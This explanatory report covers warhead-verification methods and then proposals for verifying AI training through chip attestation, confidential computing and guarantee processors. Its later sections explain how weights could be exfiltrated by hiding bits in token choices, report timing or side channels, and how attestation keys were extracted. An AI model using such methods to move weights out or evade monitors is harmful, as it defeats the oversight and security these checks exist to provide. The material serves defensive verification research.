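In December 2015 Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, presented the inspector's case against preloaded detectors at a meeting in Beijing. In his slides, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), he pointed out that the host owns the preload, the measurement and the result. He asked how an inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place, and whether the method needs a preload.

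Sandia's own system, CONFIDANTE, does not use one. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a rotating plastic cylinder that has neutron detectors at its centre. Wherever one side of the cylinder is open, the opposite side is solid, so the detectors receive from one object exactly the part of the signal that the cylinder blocks from the other. Suppose each object would send 100 neutrons to a detector if nothing were in the way. At one angle the cylinder might let through 30 from the first and 70 from the second, and at the next angle 55 and 45. The total is always 100. If the second object sent only 80, the totals would be 86 and 91, and the count would rise and fall as the cylinder turned.

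*Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2018) reports a test of the method on two hemispherical shells of plutonium oxide. With both shells facing the detectors the same way, 25 hours of counting gave a steady rate (p = 0.17). After the team turned one shell by 90 degrees, 15 hours were enough to reject a match (p < 0.01).

Inspectors can watch the counts arrive, because a constant rate reveals nothing about the shape of the objects. However, an image reconstructed from the mismatched counts showed where the two objects differed. The parties could reduce this risk by not recording the cylinder's angle, which isn't needed for the comparison, or by checking the match at intervals and stopping early.

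Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, ran twenty laboratory trials, developed authentication procedures, and judged the alarm rates high enough to encourage treaty compliance. This claim about deterrence is weaker than a claim that the system would catch any particular hoax. Vavrek and colleagues had objected in 2017 that Sandia had not shown its method could detect a substitute neutron source of the same shape and strength, and the 2018 test did not address this. Marleau and colleagues suggest comparing gamma rays as well, which would make such a substitute harder to build.

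### A computer from before the problem existed

Kütt and Glaser kept the information barrier but replaced the modern computer inside it. Their prototype, IBX II, uses an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Designers of earlier barriers had also called for simplicity, but one American system ran Windows XP.

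An old processor such as the 6502 helps with both halves of the dilemma. It has so few transistors that there is little room for functions that could leak the host's secrets. The inspector can consider a hidden switch unlikely, because the chip was designed forty years before anyone specified the inspection device. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so each side can compare a sample with a public design.

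The prototype records gamma rays with a sodium iodide detector, sorts them into 12 energy groups and compares the result with a stored template, much as TRIS does. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for experts on both sides to check every instruction. To test it, Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and cobalt-60 with a little caesium-137 as the false one. They measured each item 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate.

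Using an old processor doesn't remove every reason for distrust. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a forger could put a modern chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser hope to detect this with X-ray microscopy or by establishing the chip's age. The software is new, and so are the two plug-in cards that supply the detector's voltage and convert its signal into numbers. The parties still have to store the secret template, perhaps on punched cards. The prototype can also save spectra to a floppy disk, which is useful for testing, but no host would accept this feature in an inspection. As with earlier barriers, the inspector could probably examine only duplicates of the machine, though these are easy to find for such a common computer.

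### A neutron beam and 500 simple parts

In May 2026, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory proposed a design without software. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) describes an encryption foil combined with a circuit of about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, each large enough to test individually. The circuit discards most of the signal, and the foil conceals the warhead's properties in what remains. The circuit doesn't encrypt anything, although the published design files are titled "Electric cryptography".

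A generator sends out a short pulse of neutrons, and the faster ones reach the detector first, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of 8.8 electronvolts, which arrive after about 56 microseconds. The circuit works as follows:

1. When the pulse ends, a capacitor starts charging at a constant rate, so its voltage measures the time that has passed.
2. Two comparators open an electronic gate when the voltage reaches one agreed level and close it at another. Outside this period the circuit sends the detector's signal to ground.
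3. The next stage accepts only pulses of the size that neutrons produce.
4. A row of lamps shows the number of accepted pulses in binary, and an operator times the count with a stopwatch.

The inspector gets one count from 54 to 58 microseconds, where uranium-235 absorbs, and another from 95 to 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope does. The ratio of the two count rates falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases. Only 15 components carry the complete signal, so the host can concentrate its search for leaks on them.

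Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations. The comparison excludes a day when the generator was unstable. The same calculation with that day's uncorrected figures gives a difference of about three standard deviations. Kowitt and colleagues corrected the figures with a digital instrument, which the finished system is not supposed to use, and they plan to replace it with a second analog counter. They have not tested plutonium or a hoax with the wrong shape.

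They argue that even vintage computers contain stored software and programmable logic that somebody must authenticate, whereas their circuit has neither. This is a fair point, but they go too far in saying that every digital platform contains parts smaller than a micron, because the 6502 was made with 8-micron technology. Their circuit is also harder to adapt, since changing the measurement means adjusting or rebuilding hardware. They acknowledge that somebody could insert a rigged part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not dealt with authenticating the detector, its power supply, the cables or the generator.

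To check the equipment, they suggest that the inspector supply n copies and the host take all but two apart. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n−1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies, which is the chance that the two remaining copies are the only two altered. If the inspector altered just one of the ten, it would have a 20 percent chance of being left intact, and one leaking copy might be enough.

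### Where the trust goes

These methods greatly reduce the dilemma for electronics that never handle a secret. In the Princeton method, for instance, each side can bring its own counter to monitor the neutron source, and the inspector can study the generator's controls for as long as they like. The two sides no longer need to compete for last private access to such equipment, because letting the inspector examine it after the measurement no longer risks revealing a secret.

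But all these methods compare one object with another, which leaves the initialisation problem unsolved. If the reference warhead is a dummy, the equipment will correctly report that all the other dummies match it. Even if the inspector picks the reference from a deployed missile, the parties must guard it through every later comparison, because the Princeton method and CONFIDANTE need the object itself, not a stored template. Vavrek and colleagues consider it an open question how to establish the first genuine warhead, and note that a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Marleau and colleagues point out that if the parties compare many items now and confirm one of them as genuine later, that confidence extends to all the items that matched it.

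The Princeton method also depends on a correct preload, and the MIT method on a correct foil. Random pairing protects the inspector from a false preload, but the basic MIT method has no equivalent protection for the foil. A hoax that let twice as many X-rays through would pass if the host secretly swapped the foil for one that gave half the signal. Vavrek and colleagues therefore propose joint custody of the foil between the two measurements, which again requires seals and cameras that both sides trust.

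In the Princeton method, the inspector takes some of the host's detector tubes home to check their calibration, and can ask for used tubes to be reset and tested again. The 2014 paper describes the used tubes as unclassified, but the 2016 protocol allows the inspector only to count bubbles, not to measure the radioactivity that neutrons leave in the tubes, presumably because this might reveal the preload. The host would probably want to keep the tubes for a while before releasing them.

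Small preload errors can also become detectable over many inspections. Philippe and colleagues' preloads were off by up to 2 percent. In the three-detector example, a 2 percent error in detector 1's preload would be 14 counts, too small to distinguish from the random variation of 32 counts in one inspection. If the same error recurred over 100 warheads, the variation in the average would fall to about 3 counts, and the inspector could see the error and perhaps estimate the preload from it. The host therefore has to measure its own warheads very accurately beforehand.

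The main limitation of a zero-knowledge measurement is that it protects only what the agreed detector records. The warhead still emits gamma rays in every direction, and an undeclared germanium crystal inside CONFIDANTE's plastic cylinder could collect the full spectrum while the official count stayed flat. The host therefore still has to search everything that comes near the warhead, and will probably prefer to supply the equipment itself. A plastic cylinder or a glass tube is much easier to search than a computer, but the inspector still has to check whatever the host supplies. Vavrek and colleagues say that weapons laboratories must assess the security of any such method before a treaty can use it, and the published tests have used stand-ins instead of warheads.

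## Proposals to build verification into AI chips (2023–2026)

Arms control researchers have tried to keep complex chips out of the equipment used to inspect warheads, because a hidden switch is hard to find in a modern processor. Inspectors under an AI agreement could not avoid such chips, because they would be checking data centres full of them. Several proposals since 2023 would therefore use the processors themselves as verification instruments. The chip that trains an AI model would also sign a record of what it had done, and the inspector would check the record.

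### What an inspector would check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how rival governments could verify where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a test result comes from the right model. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it relies on figures that companies report themselves, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

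*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that starts from the host's declaration, as a warhead treaty would. The inspector has to establish that the chips did the declared work, that this work follows the rules, that the same chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that the host has no hidden data centres. The scheme covers only the use of thousands of chips for months, so it does not affect small users.

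The host is the company that runs the data centre, together with its government, and the inspector is a rival state. The host's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, whereas a leaked warhead measurement gives only clues to the warhead's design.

### The chip's designer and manufacturer

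In the nuclear projects, the two states or their laboratories built the instruments or chose the parts. A data centre buys its AI chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which has another company manufacture them. According to Ansari, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the most advanced manufacturing in 2023. The dilemma therefore also involves the chips' designer and manufacturer, which may come from one of the two sides.

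If a Chinese data centre runs Nvidia chips under an agreement with the United States, the inspector's side has supplied the equipment, and China has to make sure that it contains no hidden means of remote access. If an American data centre runs the same chips, the host's side has supplied them, and China has to make sure that they record their work accurately. A reciprocal treaty would raise both problems.

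In both cases the host keeps the chips for years, so they count as host-provided under Brotz's rule, which classifies equipment by the last party to have sole control of it. Host-provided equipment was fairly easy for the host to certify in the nuclear cases because the host's own experts had built or thoroughly searched it. The host may be unable to search an AI chip thoroughly. The Nvidia H100, which is widely used, has 80 billion transistors and a proprietary design.

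Baker and colleagues assume the worst case for the inspector, in which the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user all collude under their government's direction. Several computer security experts told them that this differs from the threats they normally plan for. Commercial security usually depends on trusting at least one of those companies.

### How a chip proves what it is running

The proposals build on four features that already exist in some form:

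| Feature | What it does | Who holds the key | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip runs only firmware (its low-level control software) that carries an approved signature | The designer, normally | The designer not to approve rigged firmware, and the manufacturer to build the check correctly |
| Chip identity | Each chip contains its own private key | The chip, if nobody kept a copy | The designer and manufacturer not to keep a copy, and the host not to extract the key |
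| Remote attestation | The chip signs a statement of what firmware it is running | The chip signs, and the designer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip | Everyone in the two rows above |
| Confidential computing | The chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, for an agreed program | Each party, until the chip has proved which program it is running | The designer and manufacturer, and both parties must also check the program |

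In remote attestation, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number r. The chip returns

s = Sign(k, H(firmware), r),

where k is its private key and H(firmware) is a hash of its firmware. The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the hash with the expected one. The random number stops the host from replaying an old answer, as it did in TRIS.

Another weakness of TRIS is that a rigged device could hash clean software while running something else. Secure boot partly fixes this by having a small permanent program in the chip check each later program before it starts. The inspector then has to trust the permanent program and the circuits around it. Baker and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart layer by layer to read the memory that holds the permanent program.

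The designer normally supplies the correct hash, but an inspector who distrusts the designer needs another source. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host and inspector start up a compliant system together on hardware they both trust and record the resulting hash.

Firmware approval is equally sensitive, because whoever holds the signing key can change what the chip does after both sides have examined it. Baker and colleagues propose cancelling the designer's key and letting the inspector approve firmware instead. Few hosts would accept that, since the inspector could approve firmware that copied the weights. Requiring both signatures would protect both sides, but either side could delay an urgent security repair.

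Scher and Thiergart consider the chip's private key the main security problem. A chip can prove its approximate location by answering a message from a server whose position the inspector knows. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The host can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless it extracts the key. With the key, it can answer from an ordinary computer near the server and send the chip anywhere.

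Remote checks also need a connection to the chip, and a host may want to keep its most sensitive data centres off outside networks. Baker and colleagues note this conflict for one version of attestation, in which the inspector sends queries at random times and expects quick answers.

### Confidential computing as an information barrier

Cloud customers use confidential computing to keep their data from the company that owns the computers. In an inspection, it would work much like an information barrier. The host encrypts its model and the inspector encrypts a set of test questions. Both sides examine the test program beforehand. The chip proves that it is running that program, receives the keys, runs the test and releases a signed result, such as pass or fail.

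A warhead barrier protects only the host's secrets, but this one also protects the inspector's, because a host that saw the test questions could train the model to answer them well. The host cannot tell whether a question is designed to extract information, so Baker and colleagues would limit the output to a very small amount. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

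Checking a whole training run this way is harder because thousands of chips share the work. Ansari reports that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips. This may be out of date, because it relies on a 2025 report that also mentioned Nvidia's plan to add the feature in its next generation.

### Early proposals by Shavit and CNAS

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed one of the first complete schemes. As Ansari describes it, firmware on the chip would save snapshots of the weights during training and either store a hash of each one or send it to a server the inspector trusts. The host would also supply a transcript of the training. Inspectors would compare the transcript with the logs of a sample of chips, and re-run parts of the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

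In this scheme, the chip only records the weights at certain moments. The re-run shows whether the declared data and code could have produced them. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow for training at this scale and left the design of a secure and efficient transcript check to later work.

In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop suitable hardware features, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter service. The chips only have to make tampering evident, because inspectors can still visit.

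### Certificates for every workload

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, meaning six sets of methods that could each check compliance on their own. The first relies on features inside the AI chip:

1. When the host loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or use of a finished model, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. Trusted system software, which secure boot keeps in place, compares the declaration with the code and data.
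3. The software tests whether the model follows the agreed rules, or records data for a later test.
4. The chip signs a certificate that ties the result to the code and data that produced it.

A host could hide a forbidden job by deleting its certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, or the inspector could compare the certificates with the total time the chips were available.

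For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 6.5 million, 700,000 are unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of an H100, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours, or a quarter of the EU threshold. The host might attribute the gap to repairs and idle time, but the same gap four months in a row would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

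Baker and colleagues consider this layer the most transparent of the six, because the others have to infer from outside what a chip did, but they also think it has severe security problems. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Designers can fix some flaws in firmware, but a flaw in the circuits usually means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

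Under the proposal, the chip's designer would disclose the relevant parts of the design so that inspectors could check it for hidden functions. Inspectors would also strip and scan a random sample of chips to check that they match the design. Because a modern chip can have about 100 layers, inspectors could use many copies and strip each one down to a different layer. The Los Alamos teardown took the same approach with a far simpler object.

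Even with perfect chips, the system software would have to recognise weights and data that the host had disguised. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. A host could encode a forbidden model in output that looks harmless. Another way to cheat is to add rigged chips to a cluster of trustworthy ones, and the proposed defence is for chips to check one another's certificates before they work together.

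### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose leaving the AI chip largely as it is and adding a second, simpler chip. They call the devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Their report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is the first of three commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. It could read everything entering or leaving the chip, and would encrypt and sign outgoing data. Processors in many devices could combine their records into one claim, for example that a training run stayed under a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If someone opened the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the private keys and could permanently disable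 the AI chip.

The processor could also enforce rules. It might halt a training run once the model passed an agreed capability level, or stop working unless the owner installed an update every three months. The chip's owner could control the rules, or any change could require approval from several governments. Enforcement makes certification harder, because the host must consider whether the inspector could shut down its data centres in a crisis.

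The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers designs for new chips, ways to retrofit existing ones, and a version that uses the component connecting a server to the network. A retrofit would avoid waiting for a new generation of AI chips. It would also let the parties choose a supplier for the guarantee processor other than the AI chip's designer, which would reduce the third-party problem for that processor but not for the AI chip beside it.

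### How two blocs could trust the same device

The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), deals most directly with the dilemma. It describes three ways to agree on a design.

The quickest option is to vet an existing security chip, preferably an open-source one such as OpenTitan. But reviewers may miss a subtle, intentional weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

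A new joint design would take longer, but each side could ask the other to justify every choice. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because experts can check software and processor logic mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

States or blocs that cannot work together could each supply a processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if the outputs differed, so a back door in one processor could not change the result unnoticed. This recalls Sandia's idea of giving each party its own "black" side. Both parties would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from each party around it. Either party could also disable the other's data centres by making its own processor give a different output, a risk Aarne and Petrie don't discuss in this context.

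Even if the parties agree on a design, they still need to know whether each finished device matches it. Aarne and Petrie want international observers in the factories, tests by a party other than the manufacturer, and random allocation of devices to customers. They also want about one finished device in a thousand to be taken for extensive testing. By the same kind of calculation as for the Mayak canisters, the chance of picking at least one rigged device is 63 percent if 1,000 devices are rigged and 95 percent if 3,000 are. A host that wanted to hide a large training run would need at least that many, so sampling would work fairly well against it. Sampling gives almost no protection against the theft of a model, because Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough for that, and the chance of picking that device is 0.1 percent.

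These figures also assume that the tests recognise a rigged device. Aarne and Petrie accept that the parties might scan only some of the sample in detail. If they scanned one in ten of the sampled devices, and only a scan could reveal the rigging, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 rigged devices would fall to about 10 percent.

### China's questions about the H20

A dispute in 2025 suggests how a host might react to chips from the other side. In May, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require tracking technology in AI chips to detect smuggling and leave room for remote kill switches later. In July, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a chip with reduced performance, to China.

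About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over documents, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the translation by Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. These were reasons for suspicion, not evidence that anyone had found a back door in the H20.

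Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then opposed American proposals to require such controls in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025).

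Beijing may have had other motives, such as promoting Chinese chips, and Nvidia had sales to protect in both countries. But a supplier's denial, even if true, cannot certify its chips. China would have needed the design and a way to compare it with the chips it had bought.

The episode also exposes a difficulty for the verification proposals. Tracking and licensing under a treaty would use much the same circuits as the hidden controls China suspected. The host would know about these features and consent to them, unlike the controls Reber objected to, but it would still have to check that they did only what the treaty allowed.

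### Readiness and present use

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, using published accounts and taking the more cautious view where they disagree. Some of the ratings are:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspections, rough detection of AI activity from power use |
| Near-term | Location checks by software, attestation based on existing commercial features |
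| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip, verifying workloads by confidential computing, Shavit's training checks, guarantee processors, attestation that can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with several states' cryptographic approval |

Attestation appears twice because the two uses face different adversaries. A company trying to avoid a licence would mostly attack the software, and existing features handle such attacks reasonably well. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari thinks a state could not do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a back door inserted during design or manufacture more dangerous because it would reach every chip in a production run.

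If the CNAS estimates are right, a programme starting in late 2026 would have enough chips in service between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart thought companies could design and test one retrofitted flexHEG in less than two years, but their estimate excludes the time needed to install it widely and persuade a rival state to trust it. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, which is very little for a device that has to resist a major power.

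Chips with the basic features are already in commercial use. The H100 has secure boot, a private key fused in at manufacture and remote attestation. Huawei, Google and Graphcore, a British chip company, have also introduced or announced forms of confidential computing. These features protect cloud customers who trust the chip's designer. An American study that Ansari quotes found that the H100's protections do not secure the chip's operation against physical attack, and during an inspection the chip would be in the host's own building. None of the proposals describes a finished guarantee processor, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

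## What a verification device could leak from an AI data centre

A guarantee processor that can read everything entering or leaving an AI chip can also pass some of it to the inspector. A firmware update or a power meter could also leak information. The host therefore has to certify this equipment as carefully as a weapons laboratory certifies a radiation detector, and the host has more kinds of secret to protect.

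### Four kinds of secret

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting models, data and code from unauthorized access, especially theft. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a US organisation concerned with AI risk), assumes that a hostile inspector would want the weights, the code and the training data. The attestation record is a fourth kind of secret, because it reveals how much the data centre can do and when.

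The model's weights are usually the largest secret, and a thief could use them almost immediately. Training algorithms and code are much smaller. A method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given capability may fit on a few pages, and it would help a rival with every later model.

User and workload data include customers' conversations, documents companies submit, and training data. Much of this data belongs to people who never agreed to the inspection, and the host may have a legal duty to keep it from a foreign government.

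Facts about capacity and schedule leak even when every device works correctly. If the certificates show that 20,000 chips stopped training in March and started running a new model in April, the inspector learns the size of the training run and roughly when to expect a new product. Hashes hide the content of the records, but not how many there are or when they arrive. The host cannot prevent this leak completely, because nobody can check how a data centre is used without learning something about its capacity. The parties have to agree on how much to disclose, as the parties to START did with missile counts.

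### How long a theft would take

If a secret contains S bits and data can leave at r bits per second, a theft takes

t = S / r.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion one-byte weights | 8 × 10¹² | 250 years | 93 days | 2 hours |
| 100 megabytes of source code | 8 × 10⁸ | 9 days | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
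| 100-kilobyte description of an algorithm | 8 × 10⁵ | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds | under a millisecond |
| A cryptographic key | 256 | 0.3 seconds | under a millisecond | under a microsecond |

A verification system could easily need a bandwidth of one kilobit per second. For example, if each of 10,000 chips sent a one-kilobyte certificate every day, the certificates would average about 930 bits per second. At that rate, a thief could steal the description of the algorithm in about 14 minutes, but the weights would be obsolete long before the thief had them all.

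A rate limit protects the weights far better than it protects the algorithm. The host could make stealing the weights take a year by keeping the rate below about 250 kilobits per second. To protect a description of the algorithm for as long, the limit would be one bit every 40 seconds, and even a single yes or no per day from each of the 10,000 chips would exceed that.

The item in the last row of the table limits how much encryption can help. A thief who has copied the encrypted weights from a network needs only the key to read them. This may be one reason why Cankaya wants no confidential data to leave the facility, even encrypted.

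An attacker could also compress the weights before stealing them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model 16-fold, to about one bit per weight, and its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percentage points after some retraining. At one bit per weight, the times in the first row would be one-eighth as long, so the theft would still take about 30 years at a kilobit per second but only 12 days at a megabit per second.

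Useful knowledge may fit in even less data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions. The answers helped it solve between 7 and 38 percent of the harder problems that it had failed and the larger model had solved. But the small model did almost as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its own work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can carry much knowledge, and the arithmetic above is a better reason to doubt that rate limits can protect an algorithm.

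### Updates and keys

Petrie and colleagues describe an option in which guarantee processors would have to install an update every three months. The host's experts would then have to certify new software four times a year. A harmful update could come from the inspector, from the company that signs the firmware, or from someone who had stolen the signing key.

Device keys are a separate risk. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights before they leave a device, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. This would let a company run its model abroad without handing it over. However, anyone with an approved device's private key could impersonate that device, and the company's system would send them weights they could decrypt. An authority that certifies device keys could also get the weights by certifying a fake device.

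### Side channels

A verification device could hide a message in the timing of its reports, and the host could read every word and still miss it. If the device can send a report at any of 1,024 moments, the choice of moment carries ten bits. Leaking the description of an algorithm this way would take more than 200 years at one report a day, but only eight days at 10,000 reports a day.

Chips also give off unintended signals. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of Nvidia's confidential computing, cites studies that found electromagnetic and cache-based side channels in Nvidia's processors. It adds that combining the protections of the main processor and the AI chip creates more places to attack.

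Some instruments are designed to collect revealing signals. An inspector may want to use a power meter to check that the chips did no undeclared work, but its readings would also show when a training run started, paused or failed. Smoothing the readings would hide the schedule but could also hide an undeclared run.

Even ordinary diagnostic data can carry a hidden message. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) write that the rules should limit the volume of precise timestamps, random numbers, chip temperatures and fan speeds, because nobody can recompute them afterwards. They worry that a host could use this data to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, but a rigged verification device could use the same fields to smuggle out the host's secrets.

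### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Many verification proposals rely on confidential computing to stop such leaks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of server processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With those keys they could defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections.

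Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple for someone with physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. *Attestable Audit* (2026) puts the equipment's cost below $1,000. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, because both consider such attacks outside what their products protect against. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already pointed out that the two companies exclude sophisticated physical attacks, so users have to trust the place where the machine is kept.

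Cloud customers can often accept this weakness, because the provider guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own customers. In an inspection, the machine's location determines who can exploit it. If the machine is in the host's building, the host could forge the attestation and read the inspector's secret test questions, which undermines authentication. If it is in the inspector's building, the host has to send its weights to a machine that the inspector can open, which undermines certification.

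Nvidia's H100 also has gaps that don't depend on this attack. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip, but not the AI chip's memory or the direct links between AI chips. The next generation encrypts both. When the study was written, no cloud provider offered the newer chips in confidential mode, so the researchers could not measure the overhead of these protections.

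Guards and locked doors would not have prevented the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors. Milan is an older generation, and the result does not show that newer processors have the same flaw. But a treaty might have to cover chips of many ages, and a host could choose to attest with the weakest model the rules allowed.

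### Checking a model's answers for stolen weights

The host can limit the inspector's reporting line to a kilobit per second, but it has to let the model's answers reach customers. An attacker who controls the software that generates those answers could leak the model's weights by encoding them in the choice between equally plausible words.

Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

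T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion two-byte weights and an attacker with 200,000 accounts, each receiving about ten pages of text a day. If a tenth of the output can carry hidden data, the theft takes 6,000 days, or about 16 years. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts this to about 190 days. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the attack each day, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected rises from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. One image a day per account would reduce the time for the compressed model to less than four days.

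The 32-fold compression is an assumption that Brown and colleagues have not tested on a model of this size. In their experiments, a model with seven billion weights lost 22 percentage points on the knowledge test when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, although they retrained it much less than the smaller model. Even without compression, images and video leave far more room for theft than text does, by this estimate.

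The host can check the answers by generating them again. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, then picks one using a random number derived from a "seed". If the host records the seed, a trusted server can repeat the process and compare the tokens. Small rounding differences between chips sometimes change which token is picked, so the two texts can differ even if nobody has cheated. An attacker can hide data only in changes that could pass for these rounding differences.

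Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that rounding allowed more than one possible next token at only about 2 percent of positions. An attacker who could choose between two tokens at each of those positions could hide about 0.02 bits per token, compared with nearly 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In tests on the 30-billion-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, their check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the amount possible without it. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

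The check takes fairly little compute, because the trusted server can examine all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, and the host needs to check only a random sample of answers. It rests on the strong assumptions that the trusted server is honest, nobody alters the log of questions, answers and seeds, attackers don't know which answers the server will check, and there are no side channels. The log is also a large new store of user data.

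Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 0.01 in the abstract but as 0.01 percent in the main text, so the actual rate is unclear. With 500-token answers, the first figure could mean up to five false flags per answer, and the second could mean one false flag in every 20 answers.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method meant to limit false alarms. The method first measures how often and by how much honest answers differ from the re-run. It then adds up evidence across answers and raises an alarm only when the total is very unlikely for honest traffic. It is designed to keep the chance of any false alarm below 1 percent however long monitoring lasts, provided the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

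The method raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, when the attacker didn't know the seed. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only at positions where rounding might have changed the token anyway. The table shows the results for such an attacker at the highest leak rate tested.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Simulated attacks detected within 250 answers |
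|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

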